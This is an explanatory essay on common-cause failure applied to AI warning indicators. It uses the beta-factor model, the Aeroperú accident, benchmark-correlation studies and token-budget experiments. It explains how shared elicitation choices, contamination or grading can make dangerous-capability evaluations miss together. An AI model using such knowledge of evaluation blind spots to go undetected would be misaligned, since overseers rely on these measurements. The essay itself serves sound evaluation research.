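# Common-Cause Failure Among AI Indicators: When Shared Measurement Assumptions Make Many Warnings Err Together

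## What common-cause failure is and how it applies to AI indicators

Common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail. Engineers developed the idea for nuclear plants, aircraft and other systems that carry spare pumps, valves or sensors in case one breaks. It also applies to AI indicators, which are measures such as test scores, trend estimates and incident counts that governments, AI developers and outside researchers check regularly for signs of danger. Several indicators that agree are strong evidence if each could have gone wrong without the others. But if they all rely on the same hidden assumption, they can go wrong together, and five agreeing readings may be little stronger evidence than one.

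An aircraft accident shows how common-cause failure works. On October 2, 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima at night with tape over some of its static ports, small vents in the fuselage. A maintenance worker had left the tape there after cleaning. The vents supply outside air pressure to the altimeters, airspeed indicators and air-data computers, as Lopez reported for the aviation outlet FlightGlobal. The duplicate instruments therefore all worked from the same wrong pressure. When the pilots asked the controller for their altitude, the controller's figure matched theirs only because the aircraft's transponder had sent the altimeter's reading. The plane flew into the Pacific, and all 70 people aboard died. Recovery crews found the altimeters stuck at over 9,000 feet, according to RVS's *The Aeroperu B757 Accident*, an entry in an online compendium of accidents.

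One instrument, the radar altimeter, was right because it bounces radio waves off the surface and does not use the static ports. It correctly warned that the aircraft was too low, but the crew was already dealing with a stream of contradictory alarms and did not act on the warning.

### Root causes, coupling factors and defences

Most of the theory comes from the nuclear industry, and much of it from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was, according to the NRC, the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a technique that estimates how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. The study has an appendix on common-cause failures, then called "common mode failures". Its definition covered any group of failures that depend on one another because they share a single initiating cause. In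 the same year, K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Later guidebooks include *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989), and the NRC issued updated guidance in 1998.

Engineers split a shared cause into two elements, a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, which people would have to correct to prevent a recurrence. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several components to that cause at once, such as a shared design, software, maintenance staff or location. In the Aeroperú case, the root cause was the forgotten tape, or the cleaning procedure that allowed someone to forget it, and the coupling factor was the set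 of vents that fed every pressure instrument. Both were necessary, because tape over a vent that served only one altimeter would have disabled only that altimeter.

A defence is any measure that reduces either root causes or coupling. Sturdier components, a controlled environment and regular testing reduce root causes, and Rausand and Lundteigen point out that these also help against independent failures. Separating the components, building them differently and simplifying the design all reduce coupling, although some industries avoid different designs because the added complexity makes maintenance errors more likely.

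Regulators and plant operators often argue about how far back to trace a cause. The NRC's 2018 report *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* describes an emergency diesel generator that failed to start in a monthly test because paint had stuck two parts of its fuel linkage together. The NRC treated this as a potential common-cause failure, even though nobody had recently painted the twin generator. Staff had failed to check that the first generator still worked after maintenance, and the procedure they neglected covered both generators. Even if the twin passes a test, the NRC's analysts leave its probability of failure at the usual value instead of setting it to zero. The physical fault can also differ between components. The same lax procedure might leave one valve with a wrongly set switch and another with badly installed packing.

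That argument also applies to AI tests. Suppose one test has wrong answers in its answer key because nobody checked them. If the same unchecked process produced a second test, that test may have a different fault from the same cause, such as ambiguous questions, even if its answer key is correct.

### The beta factor

Let Q be the probability that one safeguard fails when someone needs it. Fleming's model splits Q into an individual part and a shared part:

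Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with all its duplicates. For n identical safeguards, the probability that every one of them fails is approximately

P(all n fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ + βQ

The individual term shrinks quickly as n grows. The shared term, βQ, does not contain n at all.

Suppose a warning system has five indicators, each of which misses a real danger with probability 0.2. If they miss independently, all five miss with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,100 dangers. If 30% of each indicator's misses instead come from a cause shared by all five, its miss probability has an individual part of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and a shared part of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. All five then miss with probability 0.14⁵ + 0.06, which is about 0.06, or once in 17 dangers. This is nearly 190 times as often as when the indicators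 miss independently.

An evaluator who validated the five indicators one at a time would still find a miss rate of 0.2 for each, and would not detect the dependence between them. Adding indicators hardly helps, either. Under the same assumptions, two indicators both miss with probability 0.080, three all miss with probability 0.063, and five or ten all miss with probability 0.060. Once four have missed, the fifth will also miss in more than 99% of cases, so its failure to warn adds almost no information. If the indicators were independent, the fifth would still miss only 20% of the time.

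The result is sensitive to β, though even small values matter:

| Share of misses from a shared cause (β) | Probability that all five miss | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00032 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0023 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 63 |
| 0.30 | 0.060 | 188 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 625 |

A beta of 30% is at the pessimistic end for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, yields betas of 1% to 10% for sensors, and that an older checklist by Humphreys gives 30% only to a system with the worst mark on every item. But identical copies of a program contain identical defects, so Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, raised the upper limit of Humphreys' scale to 99.9% for digital control systems. AI tests are software, often run on the same model with the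 same settings, so they are closer to digital control systems than to hardware sensors.

Real components rarely share everything. Three controllers may follow the same maintenance procedure while only two of them are in the same room. Shorthill and colleagues handle this with a modified model that lets a component belong to several groups, one for each coupling factor, and adds up the groups' betas. An AI test could likewise share its time limit with every other test in a set and its scoring program with only one of them.

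Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. If ten layers of protection each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that they all fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. The same arithmetic applies to indicators, although they are meant to help people notice that harm is becoming possible, rather than to stop it.

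### How people measure AI systems

Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what a new model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models.

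A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to get the model to show what it can do. Part of elicitation is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent, for instance by running code, reading the error message and trying again. Another part is the token budget, which limits how many tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, each about the size of a short word, so the budget roughly measures how much computing power the model may use. A model with a small budget may fail a long task that it could have finished with a larger one.

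Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Benchmarks circulate on the internet and developers train models on internet text, so a model's training data may include the questions. In automatic grading, a program scores the work without a human judge, for example by running tests on the model's code or comparing a final answer with a key. Automatic grading is cheap and repeatable, but it can score only what a program can check.

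These choices bias the readings in different directions. A tight token budget, a weak scaffold or careless prompting makes an indicator underread, which means it shows less capability or risk than there is. Contamination makes it overread. Automatic grading can do either, since it rejects correct work if the answer key is too narrow and accepts broken work if the test suite is too thin. Any of these becomes a coupling factor when evaluators make the same choice across many tests. Repeating a choice is convenient, so a laboratory that has built one scaffold will tend to run all its benchmarks in it.

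Common-cause failure matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. According to Barnett and Thiergart, developers' safety plans generally call for evaluators to list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by withholding it. The plans assume that a model that does badly on the proxy tasks is unlikely to be dangerous. But with poor elicitation, a dangerous model can also do badly, which is a false negative. If every proxy task uses the same inadequate elicitation, the false negatives occur together.

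### True level, shared error and individual error

A simple model makes the problem exact. Write the reading of indicator i as

yᵢ = T + B + eᵢ

T is the true level of capability or risk, which all the indicators should track. B is the shared error, which is negative when it pushes all their readings down and positive when it pushes them all up. The last term, eᵢ, is the error specific to one indicator, such as error from an unlucky choice of questions.

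Suppose that five indicators on a common scale read 38, 41, 43, 39 and 40. Their mean is 40.2, and the usual formula for the standard error puts the uncertainty at about one point. The formula sees only the scatter among the readings, which comes from e. If a tight token budget has taken 20 points off every score, the true level is near 60 and the average is wrong by 20. In general the error of an average of n indicators has variance

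σ²(B) + σ²(e)/n

where σ² denotes the variance of each term. More indicators shrink the individual error toward zero and leave the shared error where it was. Careful repetition fails for the same reason. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the point about AI systems already in use: evaluators can measure something consistently and report it accurately and still fail to identify the capability that they wanted to compare.

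Correlation does not help to find B. Take readings over many models or many dates, and assume for the moment that T, B and the individual errors vary independently of one another. The correlation between any two indicators is then

ρ = [σ²(T) + σ²(B)] / [σ²(T) + σ²(B) + σ²(e)]

The variances of the true level (T) and the shared error (B) affect the correlation between indicators only through their sum. Suppose σ²(e), the variance of each indicator's independent error, is 2. The correlation is 0.8 if the true level has variance 8 and there is no shared error, but it is also 0.8 if the true level has variance 1 and the shared error has variance 7. The indicators agree in the first case because capability differs from model to model, and in the second almost entirely because their instruments share an error. More data from the same indicators cannot distinguish the two cases.

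When ten benchmarks rise together, the correlation alone doesn't show whether the rise is robust or the benchmarks share a fault. Benchmarks can agree without sharing a fault, just as accurate thermometers in one room agree because they measure the same temperature.

An indicator free of B, z = T + u, can distinguish the two cases, where u is an error unrelated to the others. Its covariance with any of the original indicators is σ²(T) alone, which is 8 in the first case above and 1 in the second. Even a single reading can be informative. If a sixth test, run without the token limit, gives 59 while the others cluster around 40, the limit is the most likely cause of the gap. A sixth reading of 41 would suggest that 40 is about right. For the Aeroperú crew, the radar altimeter was an indicator of this kind, while the controller's screen seemed to be one but was not.

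Contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, calls for the same remedy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists it among faults that leave the standard measurements of a training run looking healthy. To detect it, the paper proposes either membership inference, a statistical test of whether a model has seen a given text in training, or held-out questions that never entered the training data. Another public benchmark would not reveal the contamination if its questions had also leaked.

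An outlying reading can come from u, so an indicator that differs from the rest may simply be wrong, and someone has to examine how it works before trusting it over the others. B may also depend on T. For example, a token budget has little effect on the score of a weak model that gives up early, but greatly lowers the score of a strong model that could have used more tokens. In that case the readings level off together as real ability rises, which looks just like a plateau in progress.

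### Alarm rules

People who act on several indicators need a rule for combining them, and shared errors damage different rules in different ways. Simple rules range from "alarm if any indicator fires", which requires one positive reading, to "alarm if most fire", which requires three of the five. Developers' safety plans lean toward the first when success on any one dangerous task triggers precautions. A cautious analyst who waits for several trends to turn before revising a forecast is roughly following the second.

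In this example, the same five indicators each miss a real danger with probability 0.2 and give a false alarm with probability 0.1 when there is no danger. In the last column of the table, 30% of each kind of error is shared.

| Rule | Error | Independent errors | 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fires | Misses a real danger | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Any fires | False alarm | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Most fire | Misses a real danger | 0.058 | 0.081 |
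| Most fire | False alarm | 0.009 | 0.033 |

The "any fires" rule almost never misses, but it produces many false alarms. If a shared error makes all the indicators read too low, they stay silent together and the rule loses its low miss rate. People who worry about false alarms tend to prefer the "most fire" rule. That rule fails when a shared error, such as widespread contamination, makes the indicators read too high, because a majority then cross the threshold at once and false alarms become about four times as frequent.

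Changing the voting rule does not remove the common-cause part. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a system that needs one of two channels to work with one that needs two of three. The terms for individual failures differ by a factor of three, but the common-cause terms are identical because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. This is why both figures for missed dangers in the table include the same 0.06.

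### Where the analogy is loose

A generator either starts or fails to start, but AI indicators give graded readings, and a score of 62% is neither a success nor a failure until someone sets an alarm threshold. The threshold also affects the beta factor (β). A shared underread of five points does no harm if the true level is forty points above the threshold, but it stops every indicator from raising the alarm if the true level is three points above. So β changes as capability approaches the threshold, which is when a warning matters most, whereas for a set of pumps it is roughly fixed.

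The true level of ability is also unknown. Engineers can run a proof test to see whether a valve opens, but evaluators of AI learn of a miss only when a better test or an event in the world reveals more ability than earlier readings showed. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify their elicitation where the worry is misuse, since they can give themselves more access to a model than malicious users would have. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could show that they had. Because the true level is unknown, errors are easiest to notice when one indicator disagrees with the others. Indicators that err together look like a consensus, so a count of known errors will tend to understate the shared ones.

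The NRC keeps a database of common-cause events at reactors, and an international project has exchanged such data since 1994. The NRC acknowledges that its estimates average over many causes and may be too high or too low for any particular one. A separate NRC report on modelling warns that some uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. AI has no equivalent records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues 487 incidents involving AI agents, but it records what went wrong with the agents. Estimating β would require data on how often each indicator faced a real danger, how often it missed, and which others missed with it.

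Software engineers face a milder version of the same shortage and rely on expert scoring instead. Shorthill and colleagues show that the result then depends heavily on the scoring method. One method rates each of a system's 19 defences from 0 (strong) to 1 (absent) and multiplies the ratings to get beta. A system with 18 nearly useless defences, each rated 0.99, and one good defence, rated 0.1, gets a beta of 0.083, even though common-cause failure should be likely. They preferred Humphreys' method, which adds weighted scores and whose original limits match the rates of dependent failure reported for real hardware. A beta for AI indicators would also rely on expert judgement, but without hardware failure data to base it on.

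## The Open LLM Leaderboard: six scores, about two independent signals

Nobody has the failure records needed to estimate a beta factor for AI indicators, but a table of scores is enough to measure how closely the indicators agree. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured this agreement for 22 benchmarks and groups of benchmarks. One was the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked openly available models. Each model received six scores, and across 4,576 models these behaved like about 1.7 independent scores.

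The six benchmarks look different by topic, so a model that leads on all of them appears to have passed six separate checks. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, BBH has hard reasoning puzzles, MATH has competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MuSR requires reasoning through long narratives, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge in 14 subjects.

### From a table of scores to one number

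The calculation starts with a table that has one row for each task and one column for each model, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Sha and Zhao first centre the table by subtracting each task's average pass rate from its row. Without this step, the largest pattern in the table would be that some tasks are easier than others, which does not help to tell models apart.

They then apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the centred table into uncorrelated patterns, or components, each with a size σ². The first component captures as much of the variation among models as any single pattern can. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The full list of sizes is the spectrum, and effective dimensionality (ED) is its participation ratio, a measure that originated in physics:

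ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

If one component holds all the variation, ED is 1. If K components have equal shares, ED is K.

Suppose four models, A to D, attempt three tasks. Only A and B pass tasks 1 and 2, and only A and C pass task 3. Half the models pass each task, so after centring each entry is +½ or −½. Tasks 1 and 2 have identical rows, and task 3 is uncorrelated with them. The spectrum is 2, 1 and 0, which gives an ED of (2 + 1)² / (2² + 1²) = 1.8. The table contains two patterns, but ED is below 2 because one pattern is twice as large as the other.

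For the leaderboard as a whole, Sha and Zhao used the six overall scores instead of passes and failures. The first component accounted for 76% of the variance, and ED was 1.66. By their formula for random data, six unrelated scores on that many models would have an ED of almost exactly 6.

### The same figure by hand

Suppose that n scores all have the same variance and that every pair has correlation r. The sizes in the spectrum then add up to n. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation matrix, which has n ones on its diagonal and n(n − 1) entries equal to r elsewhere. So

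ED = n² / [n + n(n − 1)r²] = n / [1 + (n − 1)r²]

Six scores with r = 0.7 between every pair give 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.49) = 6 / 3.45, or about 1.7 independent signals. The leaderboard's real correlations vary by pair. For example, IFEval and MuSR correlate at 0.32, and BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96. The formula still holds with the average squared correlation over all pairs in place of r².

| Correlation between scores (r) | ED of 6 scores | ED of 12 scores | ED of 100 scores | Limit as scores are added |
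|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

As benchmarks are added, ED approaches a limit of 1/r², so at a correlation of 0.7 even a hundred benchmarks provide only about two effective signals. The formula squares r, so a correlation of −0.7 reduces ED as much as one of +0.7. Either makes one score partly predictable from the other. Replacing r² with r in the formula gives a different quantity, the number of independent scores whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated scores.

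### Where the overlap lies

The clearest overlap is between BBH and MMLU-Pro. Sha and Zhao measured their correlation in seven subgroups of models. It ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.97 among Alibaba's Qwen models. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard's ED by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval, which correlates most weakly with the rest, changed it by 0.30. An equally weighted average therefore counts nearly the same signal twice. In trials with random weights, the top-ranked model changed 38% of the time.

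Overlap also occurs within single benchmarks. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects range across the sciences and humanities, but the average correlation between two subjects is 0.95, so a model's rank in biology is a very good guide to its rank in economics. The hand formula gives 14 / (1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.1 independent signals, the same figure that Sha and Zhao report.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models can correctly call other software, using 20 categories of tasks. Sha and Zhao grouped the categories with similar results and ended up with seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for instance, tested the same skill. When they analysed 1,000 individual questions across 109 models, ED was only 1.5. The two figures differ partly because grouping counts an unusual category as a full group, whereas the participation ratio gives little weight to a pattern that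 explains little of the variance.

Topic variety is also a poor guide to independence. BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding tasks, had one of the highest EDs in the study, at 29. A hundred of its tasks that used the same programming library had an ED of about 18, compared with about 19 for a hundred tasks drawn from seven libraries. ED depended on whether the tasks separated models in different ways. Obvious features such as the libraries used, difficulty and solution length explained only 10.6% of the variation in how closely tasks agreed.

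### How literally to take 1.7

Sha and Zhao present ED as a screening statistic and an upper bound on the breadth of what a benchmark measures. Pass/fail data produce extra apparent components, and a standard correction roughly halves the ED figures. BigCodeBench had an ED of 29, but only eight of its components were larger than those in shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first component reappeared reliably, and the second did so marginally.

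The leaderboard's ED of 1.7 is less clearly an upper bound. It comes from six overall scores, so it cannot exceed six, and Sha and Zhao say that such narrow tables may underestimate ED. When they split the six benchmarks into 43 subtasks, using 188 models with public subtask scores, ED rose to 4.5. So 1.7 describes how much the six published totals overlap, not how many abilities language models have.

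The figure also depends on which models are in the table. Across the seven subgroups it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. Sha and Zhao also sorted the models by average score and calculated the ED for 500 at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the strongest models differ more because their developers trained them in different ways. The strongest models are the main concern for anyone watching for danger, and the six scores overlap less for them than the headline figure implies.

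The 4,576 models are also not independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The large sample therefore makes the correlations look more precise than they are.

### Other studies of the common factor

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one general factor, *g*, explained the correlations. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, is a technique for explaining many correlated scores with a few unobserved variables.

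Early applications to language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 27 tasks and only 29 models. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and warned that the result depends on the tasks included. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single dominant factor across 12 tests and 591 models. Later papers cite its share of the variance as either 66% or 85%. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, which would imply that the first component explains about 75% of the variance if all pairs were equally correlated.

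More recent work mostly finds one dominant dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed BBH's subtasks using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, which itself runs every model through the same tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards.

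| Source | Origin of the scores | Models | Tests | Variance in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and Zhao | Open LLM Leaderboard | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard | 4,395 | 18 at a time | at least 73% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Artificial Analysis | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | Artificial Analysis | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | Reports and third parties | 19 | 5 | 90% |
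| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Reports and leaderboards | 42 | 4 | 90% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for human tests. These studies share data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The first four rows use data from two leaderboards, Ilić and Gignac used an earlier version of one of them, and the last two collections both drew partly on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

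Epoch AI publishes a summary of the common dimension, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses models tested on several of the same benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is relative to the others, and a model gets a higher index for doing well on harder ones. The index can therefore be used to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy. Across pairs of benchmarks in its database with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as those from the same category.

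One dimension fits the scores well but not completely. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half the variance. Models scored high on a second component, which was of borderline statistical significance, if they were good at computer-based agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-ranking models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

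Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the overlap to predict missing scores. Their table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks but has scores in only 23.3% of its cells. They predicted hidden scores most accurately with two factors, and their prediction tool, BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 points. Scores on five benchmarks, covering science, expert knowledge, programming contests, general knowledge and visual puzzles, were enough to predict a model's other known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They add that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because the individual answers may show where a model fails or whether it has already seen the questions.

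### Release dates, model sizes and reversed correlations

Pooling old and new models can make scores on almost any two tests correlate. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that each new generation of models does better on both. On each test, scores vary independently within a generation with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the generations' averages vary with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation over all models is then 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. Six such tests would have an ED of only 1.4, even though they provide six independent signals within any one generation.

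Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. One of its measures, the length of task that a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 can more easily rank them differently than other benchmarks do.

Zhu estimated the size of the effect among recent models by removing the part of each score predicted by release date. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. After this adjustment, that factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to just under 60%, so a large common factor remained. When Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, the average correlation among 19 BBH subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the hand formula, that would raise the effective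 number of subtasks from roughly 2.3 to 3.7.

Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is mostly a stand-in for model size. But larger models are often more capable, so adjusting for size also removes shared signal. Zhu similarly notes that the part of the scores linked to release date includes real progress. An analysis of whether AI has become more dangerous since 2023 should keep that progress in the scores, but a comparison of two similar models released in the same month should adjust for it, because the pooled correlation overstates how well one test can substitute for another.

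The correlation between two benchmarks can even change sign from one group of models to another. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, MATH and MuSR scores correlated at about +0.5. Among the 188 models with public subtask scores, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64. This smaller group had a different mix of sizes and contained more well-known models. Size does not fully explain the reversal, because the correlation remained negative after adjustment for size within the group. The reversal may be specific to that selection of models, since the correlation was positive in all seven of the other subgroups they examined. When two scores correlate at −0.64, no weighted average of them can correlate above about 0.42 with both.

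Krakauer reports that, on a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share peaked at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then fell to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is only weak evidence that newer systems have become more specialised.

### One deep ability or many separate efforts

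Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. There are examples of both in AI. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early large language models, trained mainly to predict text, outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks.

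Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models of 2024 and early 2025 did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Even the spending is inconclusive, because training on specialised tasks might also improve performance on others.

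The Open LLM Leaderboard offers evidence for both views. Hardy and colleagues separated a general factor from the part of performance specific to each benchmark. Instruction-tuned models did much better on the part specific to IFEval and worse on the part specific to MuSR, a trade-off that a single ability would not produce. But the general factor rose consistently with model size across the people and organisations that submitted models, and separate work on each skill does not easily explain that pattern.

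Epoch AI suggests testing the deep view by finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether it follows the general trend. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, memory and mental flexibility. Over ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, but the picture-puzzle part of the reasoning test correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle this, though the second result suggests that the usual benchmarks may agree partly because they make similar demands on models.

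The dispute affects how much warning a general index can give about abilities that nobody tests. If one underlying ability drives most performance, a dangerous skill should rise along with the index. If abilities are largely separate, a developer could greatly improve one skill while barely changing the index.

### Shared signal and shared error

A low ED is evidence that scores overlap, but not by itself that they are wrong together, because it depends only on the correlations, which cannot separate the true level (T) from the shared error (B). The correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro could arise because models that reason well also know more. It could also be partly due to both benchmarks using multiple-choice questions, or to questions from both leaking into the same models' training data. Sha and Zhao likewise caution that two closely correlated items may test one ability, or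 two abilities that current models happen to gain together.

Answer format is a plausible source of shared error. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same text puzzles twice, once with eight options and once with a blank to fill in. Without the options, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 56% to 38.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 60.5%. If these effects carry over to other tests, several multiple-choice benchmarks would all overrate Claude Sonnet 4 relative to GPT-5. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and does not show that this has happened on any leaderboard.

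Hardy and colleagues looked more directly for agreement that ability could not explain. They fitted six statistical models of how abilities might produce the answers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Under all six, some questions, including questions from different benchmarks, were more closely correlated than the statistical model predicted. They attribute the leftover correlations to overlapping abilities and to artefacts of the evaluation, but do not establish how much comes from each. Their method would also miss the most serious kind of shared error, a fault that raised or lowered a language model's score on every question, because the general factor would absorb it as a difference in general ability.

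The same limitation applies to predicting scores. If a tight token budget lowered a new model's scores on five benchmarks, BenchPress would predict a sixth score that was also too low. An evaluator who then ran the sixth benchmark with the same budget could mistake the match between the predicted and measured scores for evidence that both were accurate.

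## Token limits and scaffolds that lower many scores together

Tight token budgets have lowered scores on many benchmarks at once. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets to see how much the usual limits had lowered scores. Scores rose in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and academic questions, but barely changed in medicine. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the results, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

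### The budget sweep

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results on two sets of cyber tasks, which covered an overlapping group of models. On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold, which let it act, see the result and act again. Once the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary to make room for the model to continue.

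Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, it learned whether each answer was correct. An attempt counted as a success from its first correct answer onward, so one long attempt gave a result for every smaller budget. For example, an attempt that first succeeded after 4 million tokens counted as a failure at 1 million and a success at 10 million. This method saves money but may exaggerate the gains from larger budgets, because a model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have used them more efficiently.

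Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Performance on maths and academic questions rose by about 22%, although the academic questions had a limit of 5 million tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the budget, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, had found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points.

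How much a normal evaluation misses depends on its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the usual budget for each of the five main benchmarks, converting limits on time or turns into tokens where necessary.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
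| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

For the two software benchmarks, the last column measures the gain from the top of the usual range. An evaluator who already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro would gain almost nothing from a higher limit, so most of the 25% gain on software matters only to evaluators with budgets nearer 1 million. AISI reports that TerminalBench scores keep rising at ten times the usual public budget, but that comparison appears to start from the bottom of the range.

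Readers of a published score often cannot tell which case applies. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, including developers' reports and leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget. The estimate of the gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems and the benefit varied widely between models.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks

An agent normally rereads its whole history before each action. Its token use therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of actions, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs that coding benchmark. If every action adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the agent uses about 2.5 million tokens in 50 actions and 10 million in 100. Summarising the history slows this growth, but a long task still uses far more tokens than a short one.

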